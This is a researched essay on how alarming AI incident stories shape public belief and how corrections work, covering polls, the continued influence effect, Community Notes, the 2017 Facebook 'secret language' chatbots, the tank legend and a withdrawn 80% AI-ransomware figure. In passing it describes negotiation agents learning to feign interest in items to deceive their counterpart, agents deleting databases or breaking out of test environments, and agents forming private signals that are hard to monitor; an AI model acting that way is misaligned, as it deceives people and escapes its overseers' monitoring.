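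Personal use of AI is another influence, and it may reduce concern. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, against 29% of heavy users. The gap exists partly because people who dislike AI avoid it. But *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same 5,899 people in 2022 and 2024, and among those who had been unsure, ChatGPT users had about three times the odds of coming to see AI in healthcare as beneficial. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in under two years. Growing use could therefore offset growing alarm, leaving poll results flat.

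Overall averages can also hide opposite shifts by party. Rutgers found overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest almost unchanged at 46%, but it had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The earlier survey came around the time of the 2024 election, so people may partly be judging the government that oversees AI. A frightening incident would more likely have moved both parties in the same direction. Worry about jobs also differs by party. In the spring, 50% of employed Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans.

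Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, the sharpest change in Annenberg's data, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed flat. When Quinnipiac asked opponents why they objected, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, neither of which has much to do with AI systems misbehaving.

More frequent polling would help only a little. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, set up an automated survey that had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people by the end of May 2026. With about 11 people a day, each daily estimate has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. Pooling a week of responses reduces it to about 11 points, still far more than one story is likely to move opinion.

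Researchers could also compare the people Rutgers interviewed before July 21 with those it interviewed afterward. This would narrow the comparison to days, but people who answer a survey late may differ from those who answer early, and Hugging Face's announcement the week before makes July 21 a less clear dividing line. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* likewise leaves open whether media coverage causes negative views of AI or is only correlated with them.

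### Do stories only confirm what people already think?

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They mostly accept messages that fit what they already believe, and they often use false rumors to justify attitudes they already had. Many people who say they believe a rumor don't act as though it were true. In 2016, a rumor claimed that children were being held captive in a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle, while other believers only left bad reviews. On this view, the people who accept alarming AI stories are mainly those who were already worried about AI.

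Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about AI risk change little. Self-described experts in the Harvard audience barely changed their views, Annenberg's panel expected about as much harm in summer as in spring, and Hoes and Gilardi's readers still worried most about immediate harms whatever headlines they saw.

Random assignment makes it hard to say that stories change nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's groups were alike on average before they read anything, so the headlines must have caused the difference afterward. But the average rise of 0.28 points doesn't show who moved. Everyone may have become slightly more worried, or about one person in four may have moved up a full point. If those people were already the most worried, Mercier would be largely right. Researchers could check this by using answers given before reading to compare the effect on worried and unworried people.

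Mercier's argument is probably weakest where people have no settled view to reinforce, which is common with AI. The Harvard newcomers changed their views the most, and few people had an opinion about coding agents before they started deleting databases. A slightly stronger belief can also be enough to affect a decision that takes little effort. Longoni and colleagues found that reading about an algorithm's failure could make people less inclined to apply for public services, so some could miss out on services they were entitled to.

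## What corrections change and what they leave behind

A reader who believed that an AI agent had deleted a Swedish television season could learn from TV4 a day later that a person had done it. But false information continues to affect people's reasoning after they accept that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known version of the experiment in 1994, borrowing the story from two earlier researchers. Their 1993 conference paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, describes two experiments in detail.

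Students read 13 short messages that seemed to come from an ongoing investigation. A fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which the paint and gas would explain. In the eleventh, the same investigator says the closet had been empty. The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task, and answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?"

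The first experiment had 61 students. Those who never saw the correction relied on the paint and gas in 3.9 answers on average, and those who saw it relied on them in 3.4. That difference could be due to chance, although 80% of the students who saw the correction remembered it. A third group read only that a store across the street sold paint and gas, and relied on them in 1.1 answers. Most of that group also remembered what the store sold, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. Students relied on the paint and gas more often when these explained the fire.

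Yet when the researchers asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas. The false cause appeared mainly in answers to other questions. Similarly, the story about the Swedish season might still affect whether someone gives an agent access to a server, even if they know that no AI deleted the season.

In the second experiment, 81 students read one of four versions. Some learned that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

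| What the students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction: the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| No paint or gas, only evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

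Simply denying the false report about paint and gas changed almost nothing. A denial that also gave arson as the cause removed about three quarters of the gap between students who had read the false report without a correction and students who had never read it. But the students who learned of the arson still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as anyone else who had read about them.

The effect has held up, but it is probably smaller than the 1994 paper suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 of their 60 points to answers based on the report, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read the report. An even split would give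 15. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, down from 1.52 in 1994.

An earlier attempt, Connor Desai and Reimers' *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (2019), found no difference between the groups. However, its comparison group had read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas, though they had not read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the mention alone might have given people the idea. Laurent and colleagues point out that the result could also mean the correction worked completely.

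### Two explanations

One explanation is that readers build a mental picture of an event (a situation model), and a correction that offers no alternative explanation leaves a gap in it. If the closet was empty, nothing explains the explosions, and people prefer a complete but partly wrong account to an incomplete one. The other explanation is that people remember both the claim and its correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. Both explanations could be true.

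In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 participants read a report about a waterworks that shut down after many fish died. The report first blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then withdrew the accusation. Each statement came from either a journalist or a blogger. Some participants learned the source just before reading the statement, and others only afterward, though still long before they judged what had happened.

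Learning late that the correction came from a journalist did not help, though it should have if the problem were recalling the correction. When participants knew the sources beforehand, a claim from a journalist had more lasting influence than one from a blogger, and a correction from a journalist removed more of the claim's influence. The researchers also asked participants midway through how they understood the events. Those answers fully accounted for the effect of the first source's credibility and partly accounted for the effect of the corrector's. The experiment therefore favors the first explanation, although some of its results did not fit it either.

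This suggests that in AI stories, a warning such as "according to anonymous sources" belongs right beside the claim. Readers who see the warning three paragraphs later may already have built the claim into their understanding.

### How much corrections achieve on average

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give different impressions of how well corrections work. In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined 52 samples from eight research reports, with 6,878 people in total. Corrections lowered belief in false claims by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect. But people who had read both a claim and its correction still believed the claim more than people who had never read it, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. False beliefs lasted longer when people had thought of their own reasons for them.

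Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found a much smaller remaining effect of misinformation after correction in 2020. Across 32 studies and 6,527 people, the correlation was −0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. They also compared explanations for the effect, and *Debunking health myths on the internet* reports that the mental-model account, the first of the two above, had the most consistent support.

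In 2023 Chan and Dolores Albarracín looked only at false claims about science. They combined 205 results from 74 reports, covering 60,861 people. On average, corrections improved beliefs by 0.19 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included zero. Corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the issue wasn't politically polarized.

The choice of claims probably explains part of the disagreement. Many people already have firm views on vaccines or the climate, but nobody has a stake in a warehouse that researchers invented. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections are about 60% less effective against real misinformation than against invented claims. Corrections still help outside the laboratory. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from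 the American Psychological Association, cites successful fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

Correcting an AI incident story probably works better on its details than on the broader beliefs it influenced. Few people have a prior view on who deleted a particular database, so correcting that detail should work fairly well. Beliefs about whether AI is getting out of control are older and more personal, and the story's effect on them may outlast the correction.

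### Does a correction ever backfire?

Some people worry that correcting a false belief makes it stronger, an outcome researchers call the backfire effect. A 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous. In their first experiment, 130 students read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq might have given weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Some versions added that investigators had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than those who didn't to believe that Iraq had the weapons and hid or destroyed them just before the invasion.

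That result came from the conservative minority of a small student sample. In the second experiment, the effect for Iraq mostly disappeared, while a similar one appeared for a claim about tax cuts. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. In 2019 they reported that no correction had backfired in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many chosen because they were politically divisive.

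Evidence now suggests that repeating a false claim when correcting it helps the correction, despite fears that repetition would make the claim more familiar and so more believable. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, found that a correction worked better when it explicitly reminded people of the false claim. The reminder seems to help readers notice that the two accounts conflict.

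In 2020 Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer reviewed the research on both kinds of backfire and concluded that neither was robust. They attributed some of the confusion to unreliable measures and weak experimental designs. Backfire may still happen to some individuals, but that possibility is a poor reason to leave a false AI story uncorrected.

### What makes a correction work

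The warehouse experiments suggest that a correction should say what actually happened. TV4 did this in its statement about the deleted season, but the government could not do so for the November 2026 outages because officials had no single cause to name. If Johnson and Seifert are right, TV4's statement was much better suited to replacing the AI explanation than the government's were.

How a correction is presented matters less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) supports this, and according to the psychologists' consensus statement, corrections work about equally well whether they are friendly, neutral or rude. Explaining in detail why the claim is wrong does help, but in Chan and colleagues' 2017 analysis, more detailed corrections were associated with both larger reductions in belief and more persistent misinformation.

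Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well after a delay, or after people had heard the false claim several times. But the earliest correction is not always the best. In 2021 Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed people news headlines marked true or false, and varied when the mark appeared. A week later, people judged the headlines most accurately if they had seen the mark just after reading them, rather than before or while reading.

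The waterworks experiment showed that corrections work better when they come from a credible source. Walter and Tukachinsky found that they also work better when they come from whoever spread the false claim. The Air Force colonel who withdrew his story about a drone killing its operator made this kind of correction. AI companies are in an awkward position to correct these stories, because they know the most about their systems but also have a motive to play incidents down.

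Warnings can also come before the false claim. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) tested two kinds. A specific warning that explained the continued influence effect in detail reduced people's reliance on the withdrawn information. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts worked less well. Combining the specific warning with another explanation for the event reduced the effect further but did not eliminate it. *Vaccination against misinformation* also found that preparing people in advance, called inoculation, reduces the effect.

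Specific corrections also seem to work better than general ones after people have seen false information. Researchers who show participants false information are supposed to correct it before the participants leave. *Debriefing works* notes that a general statement is typically not enough and that the debriefing must address the particular false claim, but that fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported doing so. Anyone who runs an experiment with an invented AI incident will have to tell participants that the particular incident was invented.

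### Community Notes

On X, Community Notes contributors can propose a correction to a misleading post, which other contributors then rate. The note appears publicly only if people with differing viewpoints find it helpful. This requirement guards against partisan notes, but *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) warns that agreement may come only after most of the misinformation has spread.

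Published notes are often accurate. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But notes appear late and seldom. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note. Raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict, and 87.9% of notes never got one. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that contributors eventually rated only 10.1% of health notes helpful. By comparison, Zubiaga and colleagues found that the burst of sharing for unresolved rumors on Twitter faded in under 20 minutes.

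*Needs More Ratings* reports that notes have historically become visible after a post has received about 80% of its engagement. Even a note that stopped all further engagement could therefore prevent at most about 20%. The paper also cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. If those posts drew as much engagement as the rest, such notes would have prevented only about 2% of the engagement across all posts with a proposed note (0.09 × 0.20). Research on the system's gradual introduction likewise found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

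Since July 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes. This should get notes written sooner, but *Better with Experience* points out that they are still delayed while people rate them.

Replies to a post come much sooner than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99% of misleading posts received a fact-checking comment before anyone wrote a note. But about 79% of posts that nobody had proposed or requested a note for also received a fact-checking comment within two hours, so a single skeptical reply is a poor sign that an AI story is false.

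Notes may also work better against some rumors than others. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an experiment in which notes worked particularly well against rumors that people wanted to be true, while links to related news articles worked better against frightening ones. Most AI incident stories are frightening, so links may suit them better than notes.

### When people stop believing true reports

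In 2024 Emma Hoes and several colleagues published a study of how corrections affect belief in accurate news, based on survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw fact-checks, others tips on spotting misinformation, and others news coverage about misinformation. All three lowered belief in true information as well as false information.

A warning's effect on people's beliefs depends on what share of the stories they read is true. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, 90 of them true, and a warning lowers their chance of believing each one by five percentage points. On average, they will believe 4.5 fewer true stories and 0.5 fewer false ones. If half the stories were false, they would believe 2.5 fewer of each. These numbers are only illustrative, and a warning may affect belief in true and false stories by different amounts.

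Nobody knows what proportion of widely reported AI incidents are real. Sources contradicted very few of the agent incidents that Wang and colleagues audited, but that doesn't prove the rest happened. If most widely reported incidents are real, telling people to distrust shocking AI stories in general could do more harm than good. That is another reason to prefer correcting the specific false claim and explaining what happened instead.

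### The Facebook chatbots

In the summer of 2017, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. People involved in the research corrected the story within days and fact-checkers followed, but writers were still returning to it nine years later.

The original study, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), was about bargaining. Two software agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each agent, and neither knew the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then improved through reinforcement learning, practicing against another agent for a reward based on the points they won.

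The agents' reward did not depend on using good English, and when the researchers let both agents learn at once, their messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore let only one agent learn and kept the other as it was after it had learned to imitate people. They also mixed in more training on human conversations. Facebook explained this in a blog post on June 14, writing that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

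The language was a crude shorthand. In one exchange, Bob said "I can i i everything else" and Alice replied that balls "have zero to me to me to me", and so on. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that repetition could stand for quantity, so saying a word five times might mean wanting five of an item.

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story changed. On July 14 the design website Co.Design published the exchange between Bob and Alice. It asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages, but correctly reported that Facebook had decided to require plain English. On July 29 the Inquisitr turned the exchange into a Terminator story. Tech Times followed the next day, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and Indian outlets took the story from IANS. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said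 that Facebook had acted because "things got out of hand". Quartz quoted a headline from the technology site BGR that claimed Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

As the story was retold, a decision to retrain two bots became a decision to shut them down out of fear. The Independent's article correctly said that the researchers had not panicked, but its headline still said that the robots had shut down after talking in their own language. A more troubling result of the same study got less attention. Without being programmed to do so, the agents had learned to feign interest in an item they did not value so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up.

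Batra responded on July 31, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". The next morning, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), many British newspapers ran similar stories, and the BBC assigned a technology reporter to check them. Gizmodo also published a correction. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

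Lewis also said that the researchers had stopped the experiments in which the bots weren't using English as people do, so a fact-check claiming that Facebook had stopped nothing would also have been wrong. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, and that this "probably" meant shutting them down for a moment. The story's important error was about why Facebook stopped the experiments. Facebook's researchers had an interest in denying that they had panicked, but their paper and the company's blog post gave the same technical reason six weeks before the alarming headlines, when they had nothing to deny.

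The correction had most of the qualities that research recommends. It was quick and detailed, came from people who knew what had happened, and gave another reason for the change. Nobody measured how many readers it persuaded. In September 2026, *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice* (Tewari, 2026) presented the episode as an early warning that AI companies had ignored. Later that month, Qué!'s Spanish article *Bob y Alice* (2026) carried a headline saying that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had "switched off" the bots and that they endanger humanity today, though the article's summary says that the AI had done nothing extraordinary.

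People also apply the secret-language story to new events. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) used similar wording about a different study. During the panic about Moltbook in early 2026, Batra said he was hearing "an echo of an echo of an echo" (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). He thought the bots had probably learned from the 2017 coverage in their training text. If so, that false story contributed to the bots' posts about wanting a secret language.

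Private machine languages are still a reasonable concern. Kahn notes that agents trained together have repeatedly developed their own signals, including in research at OpenAI in 2017, and that future agents might communicate in ways people struggle to monitor. Writers can cite the Facebook experiment as a small, real example of how that can begin without mentioning a shutdown or a panic.

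## How unverified stories enter expert and policy work

Facebook's researchers could correct the story about their bots because they had run the experiment themselves. Experts have also spread, in lectures, textbooks and scientific papers, AI stories that nobody could correct. The best known is about a neural network (a program that learns from examples) and photographs of tanks.

### The network that learned the weather

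In the usual version of the story, the US Army wants software that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers train a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly sorts photographs that weren't used in training, but on a new set it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

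Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the story, which disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network detects clouds, shadows, the time of day or a badly developed roll of film instead of the tanks. In some versions researchers discover the mistake within hours, and in others it is discovered when robotic tanks fire wildly on overcast days. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. The versions that cite a source cite another retelling.

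The story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who wrote in a 2013 email that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk about a network that detected tanks, and he suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had shown this to be true.

Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1964 published a method for recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so the team couldn't publish the results that might have answered Fredkin.

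The project's design also counts against Fredkin's guess. The researchers applied a Laplacian filter, which measures how much each point in an image differs from its neighbors. Suppose a point has a brightness of 50 and its four neighbors have 40 each. The filter gives 4 × 50 − 160 = 40. If a sunnier day adds 30 to every point, the result is still 4 × 80 − 280 = 40. A network given only the filtered image can't use overall brightness. It could still use shadows, which are the explanation in some versions of the story, although Gwern judges that the photographs had similar lighting.

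Nobody has established whether Fredkin heard about Kanal and Randall's work or what the classified reports contain. Gwern writes in one place that the story "probably never happened" and in another that it is definitely not real as usually told. The first wording fits the evidence better, because another military project could have failed in this way and left no public record.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much to spread the story. In a 1992 article, he and Stuart Dreyfus introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is research on neural networks). His book of the same year told it in nearly the same words but dropped "the legend of". Jeff Kaufman, who noticed the change, also looked for the story's source. In *Detecting Tanks*, he considered a widely used collection of images as a possible source, then ruled it out because the story had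 already appeared in the 1992 article.

Other experts passed on the tank story. A 1994 review of methods for analyzing chemical data cited a BBC television program for it, and a book published in 2000 repeated the passage almost word for word. A computer science textbook stated that the US military had carried out a project "exactly like the one we just described". In 2017 Tomaso Poggio, who directed a research center at MIT, gave The New York Times a version in which the network distinguished American tanks from Russian ones.

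In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to test whether people could spot the flaw when software explained the program's decisions. A year later, a writer described the program as a network that had learned the wrong lesson by accident.

### How citations lend authority

A citation shows where an author found a claim, but readers often take it as evidence that the claim is true. Suppose one paper offers a claim as a guess, a second cites the first as suggesting it, and a third cites the second as showing it. A fourth paper can then cite all three, and its readers see three references that all trace back to one guess with no data to support it.

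A citation may misrepresent the work it points to, or that work may contain no support for the claim. In 2009 the researcher Steven Greenberg described such problems as citation distortion. *Micropublications*, which proposes a format for linking each claim in a biomedical paper to its supporting data, credits Greenberg with showing that they are common.

Authors can unintentionally distort the record by forgetting studies that don't fit. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher describes regularly citing three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. A 2005 twin study had found very different results, but the researcher left it out of talks for a year or two, despite having worked with its authors, and noticed the omission only when writing a review.

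Retracting a paper doesn't stop people from citing it. *Post retraction citations in context* examined a 2010 article in the journal Cell that its authors retracted in 2014 over problems with its images. Of the 33 later articles the study could analyze, most cited the retracted article positively. The authors said in the retraction that they still believed their conclusions, so some researchers who cited the article may have known about the retraction and agreed with them.

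### The 80% ransomware figure

In 2025, a claim spread through the security industry that groups using AI carried out 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figure came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT Sloan's cybersecurity program and two at a security company, Safe Security.

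The researchers classified 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, about 81%, as using AI. They labeled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, but did not show that any particular attack used AI. By this method, if a gang had once used a chatbot to write an email, all its attacks would count as using AI.

The total is therefore very sensitive to each label. Without LockBit, the largest group at 815 attacks, the share falls to 52%. Without Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, it is 70%. The evidence for Akira was a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That is a prediction, and the paper's yearly table places those attacks in 2024.

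The qualifier disappeared inside the paper itself, whose subtitle calls 80% of ransomware attacks "AI-driven". Others then repeated the stronger version:

- Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote on a security news site that the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".
- Rosenquist (2025), a security blogger, titled a post *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*.
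- The technology site TechRadar reversed the number in the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.
- Stuart Madnick of MIT told a conference that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to MIT CAMS's *AI Cybersecurity Conference Meeting Summary*.

Security researchers objected that the figure didn't match what they saw. Kevin Beaumont, whom Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes, pointed to the companies that investigate attacks, which consistently find that criminals get in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody has updated. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says that critics also could not tell how the study's researchers had determined that AI was involved.

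By early November 2025, MIT Sloan had removed the paper. It also edited its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, adding a note that the working paper "is being updated following recent reviews". The note doesn't mention the 80% figure, so readers who remembered the number wouldn't learn from it that anything was wrong. TechRadar covered the withdrawal in *Well, that is awkward*. According to Pixel Envy, the same writer wrote the earlier story, and neither article linked to the other.

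Beaumont also wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", but the paper's failure doesn't support a claim that strong. The paper cited a report by the security company Check Point that described one small group, Funksec, as powered by AI. Discrediting the paper's count leaves the true share unknown, not necessarily zero.

Researchers at New York University built "Ransomware 3.0" to show that AI could carry out a ransomware attack. The program would not work outside a laboratory, but security analysts mistook it for real criminal malware, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

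### Incident reports as data

When researchers combine thousands of incident reports, a false story can end up counted in a percentage, where no reader will recognize it. Two studies from 2026 show when this matters. Both use the same three collections of press reports: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and a repository called AIAAIC.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied how companies, courts and others respond to incidents. They used a language model to identify and classify responses in 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article. The model found responses in about 6,900 articles. Depending on the collection, 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries included legal or regulatory action, and 3.3% to 4.4% included avoidance or denial.

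The study generally used the first article linked to each incident. This avoids counting heavily reported incidents many times, but the first article is also the most likely to contain an error that later reporting corrected. If a collection had listed Aftonbladet's report on the deleted television season first, the study would have used the claim about an AI agent and missed TV4's correction.

The researchers checked 375 extracted statements against the articles and found 86.7% faithful. Most of the rest had dropped the article's hedging or attribution, much as people do when they retell a story. The check only tested whether the model summarized the articles correctly, so a faithful statement could still be false.

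A few false entries would hardly change the results. If 5% of entries were false and all of those mentioned legal action, the highest share would fall from 44.6% to about 42%. The press's choice of stories is a bigger problem. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that reporters cover lawsuits and fines more readily than internal repairs, and rarely write about a company's silence. They also left in duplicates across the collections. Their list of response types is therefore more reliable than their percentages.

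*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. The researchers merged duplicate reports into 9,001 incidents and compared them with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from both before and after the event. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

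The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or concentrated power. The researchers argue that companies disclose what could cost them money, and that public authorities should make harms to others costly for companies too.

That gap would remain even if many individual records were wrong. Of the 169 incidents of harm to society, 165 involved an undisclosed risk type. Discarding false reports would raise the disclosed share to 67% only if 163 of those 165 were false. The finding that companies rarely make a specific change to their filings in response to an incident is similarly secure. They did so after 23 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.2%, and if a quarter of the incidents had never happened, the share would still be 1.6%.

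The overall figure of one half depends more on what the press covers. If the collections had included twice as many system failures, with the same disclosure rate, the undisclosed share would have been about 45%. Conclusions from the smallest group are weaker still, because it has only seven incidents in which a company had dropped a risk it once disclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues note that their sources miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

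### Courts, regulators and forecasts

Neither study measures how often incidents lead to new laws. Popchanovska and colleagues' legal category includes everything from lawsuits to changes in statutes, and a lawsuit is an unproven allegation. Their records of the lawsuit that parents brought against OpenAI over their teenage son's death, for example, contain no ruling.

Courts and regulators, however, can demand evidence that ordinary readers cannot get. When lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, the judge ordered them to produce copies of the opinions, and later fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority restricted the service and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response. Officials who only comment on an incident, as the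 Homeland Security secretary did during the November 2026 outages, don't have to go through any such procedure first.

There is less evidence on expert forecasts. The experts in the Harvard audience barely changed their estimates, but they had heard arguments, not news of an incident. An expert might reasonably react more to an agent breaking out of a test environment than to another debate.

### When the story is only an illustration

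Many experts who tell the tank story know it may be false. Neil Fraser wrote in 1998, "This story might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter." David Gerhard called it probably apocryphal in a 2003 technical report, but said it described a real difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, told it as a parable that might or might not be true.

They are right that training data can mislead a network. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that a program trained to recognize cars in one collection of images fell from 57% accuracy to 36% on another. A later study found that one program recognized horses partly by the copyright marks on the photographs. These results support the argument even if the tank story is fictional.

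The invented example still affects how serious the problem seems. In the legend, the network's accuracy fell to chance, while Torralba and Efros's programs lost accuracy but still recognized many of the objects. Gwern argues that the legend exaggerates the danger and that teachers should use real cases instead. A student who learns only the legend and later finds out it is unsupported may also conclude that the problem was never real.

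The defense doesn't apply to the ransomware figure. The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI is a measurement, and a company deciding how much to spend on security would use the number itself.

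## How far an unverified report should change a belief

Someone who reads that an AI agent has wiped a company's customer records usually can't check the story that day, but they can still decide how seriously to take it. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the report should raise or lower the probability that the event happened.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 mean that a claim would be true in one case out of 100 like it, a probability of 1%. The rule is:

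new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the event happened, as judged before the report arrived. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the event happened, divided by its probability if the event did not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a post claims that an AI agent deleted a particular company's records. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the odds that the deletion had happened were 1 to 99 before the post. A post like this has a 50% chance of appearing if the deletion happened and a 1% chance if it did not, so its likelihood ratio is 50. The new odds are 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or about 34%.

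Among 10,000 companies like this one, agents would delete the records of 100, and 50 of those deletions would lead to a post. Of the other 9,900 companies, 1%, or 99, would be the subject of a false post. Only 50 of the 149 posts, about a third, would be true. Many people would wrongly guess a much higher figure, since the post is 50 times likelier if the story is true.

A customer who has not seen the post then reports that their account with the company is suddenly empty. If this independent report has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to 500 to 99, a probability of about 83%.

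### Copies and partial copies

If a news site repeats the original post without checking it, the probability stays at 34%. The site would have repeated the post whether it was true or false, so the ratio for the copy is 1. More generally, a reader who already has one report should ask how probable the next one is given the first. Multiplying the reports' separate ratios is correct only when the reports are independent.

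Many second reports are only partly independent of the first. If a site phones the company before publishing, and this stops half of the false stories but almost none of the true ones, its article has a likelihood ratio of about 2. That means the article is about twice as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false.

| What follows the first post | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
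|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| A copy | 1 | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| An article after a partial check | 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| An independent report | 10 | 500 to 99 | 83% |
| A copy that the reader mistakes for a second, equally strong report | 50 | 2,500 to 99 | 96% |

The last row shows the effect of the mistake. One more careless copy would raise the reader's confidence above 99.9%, although the evidence would still be a single post.

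Sources can depend on one another without copying each other. Two reporters may have interviewed the same employee, or two employees may have read the same internal memo. Readers usually can't tell, so several articles that cite "people familiar with the matter" may deserve little more weight than one.

### Who could have made the report

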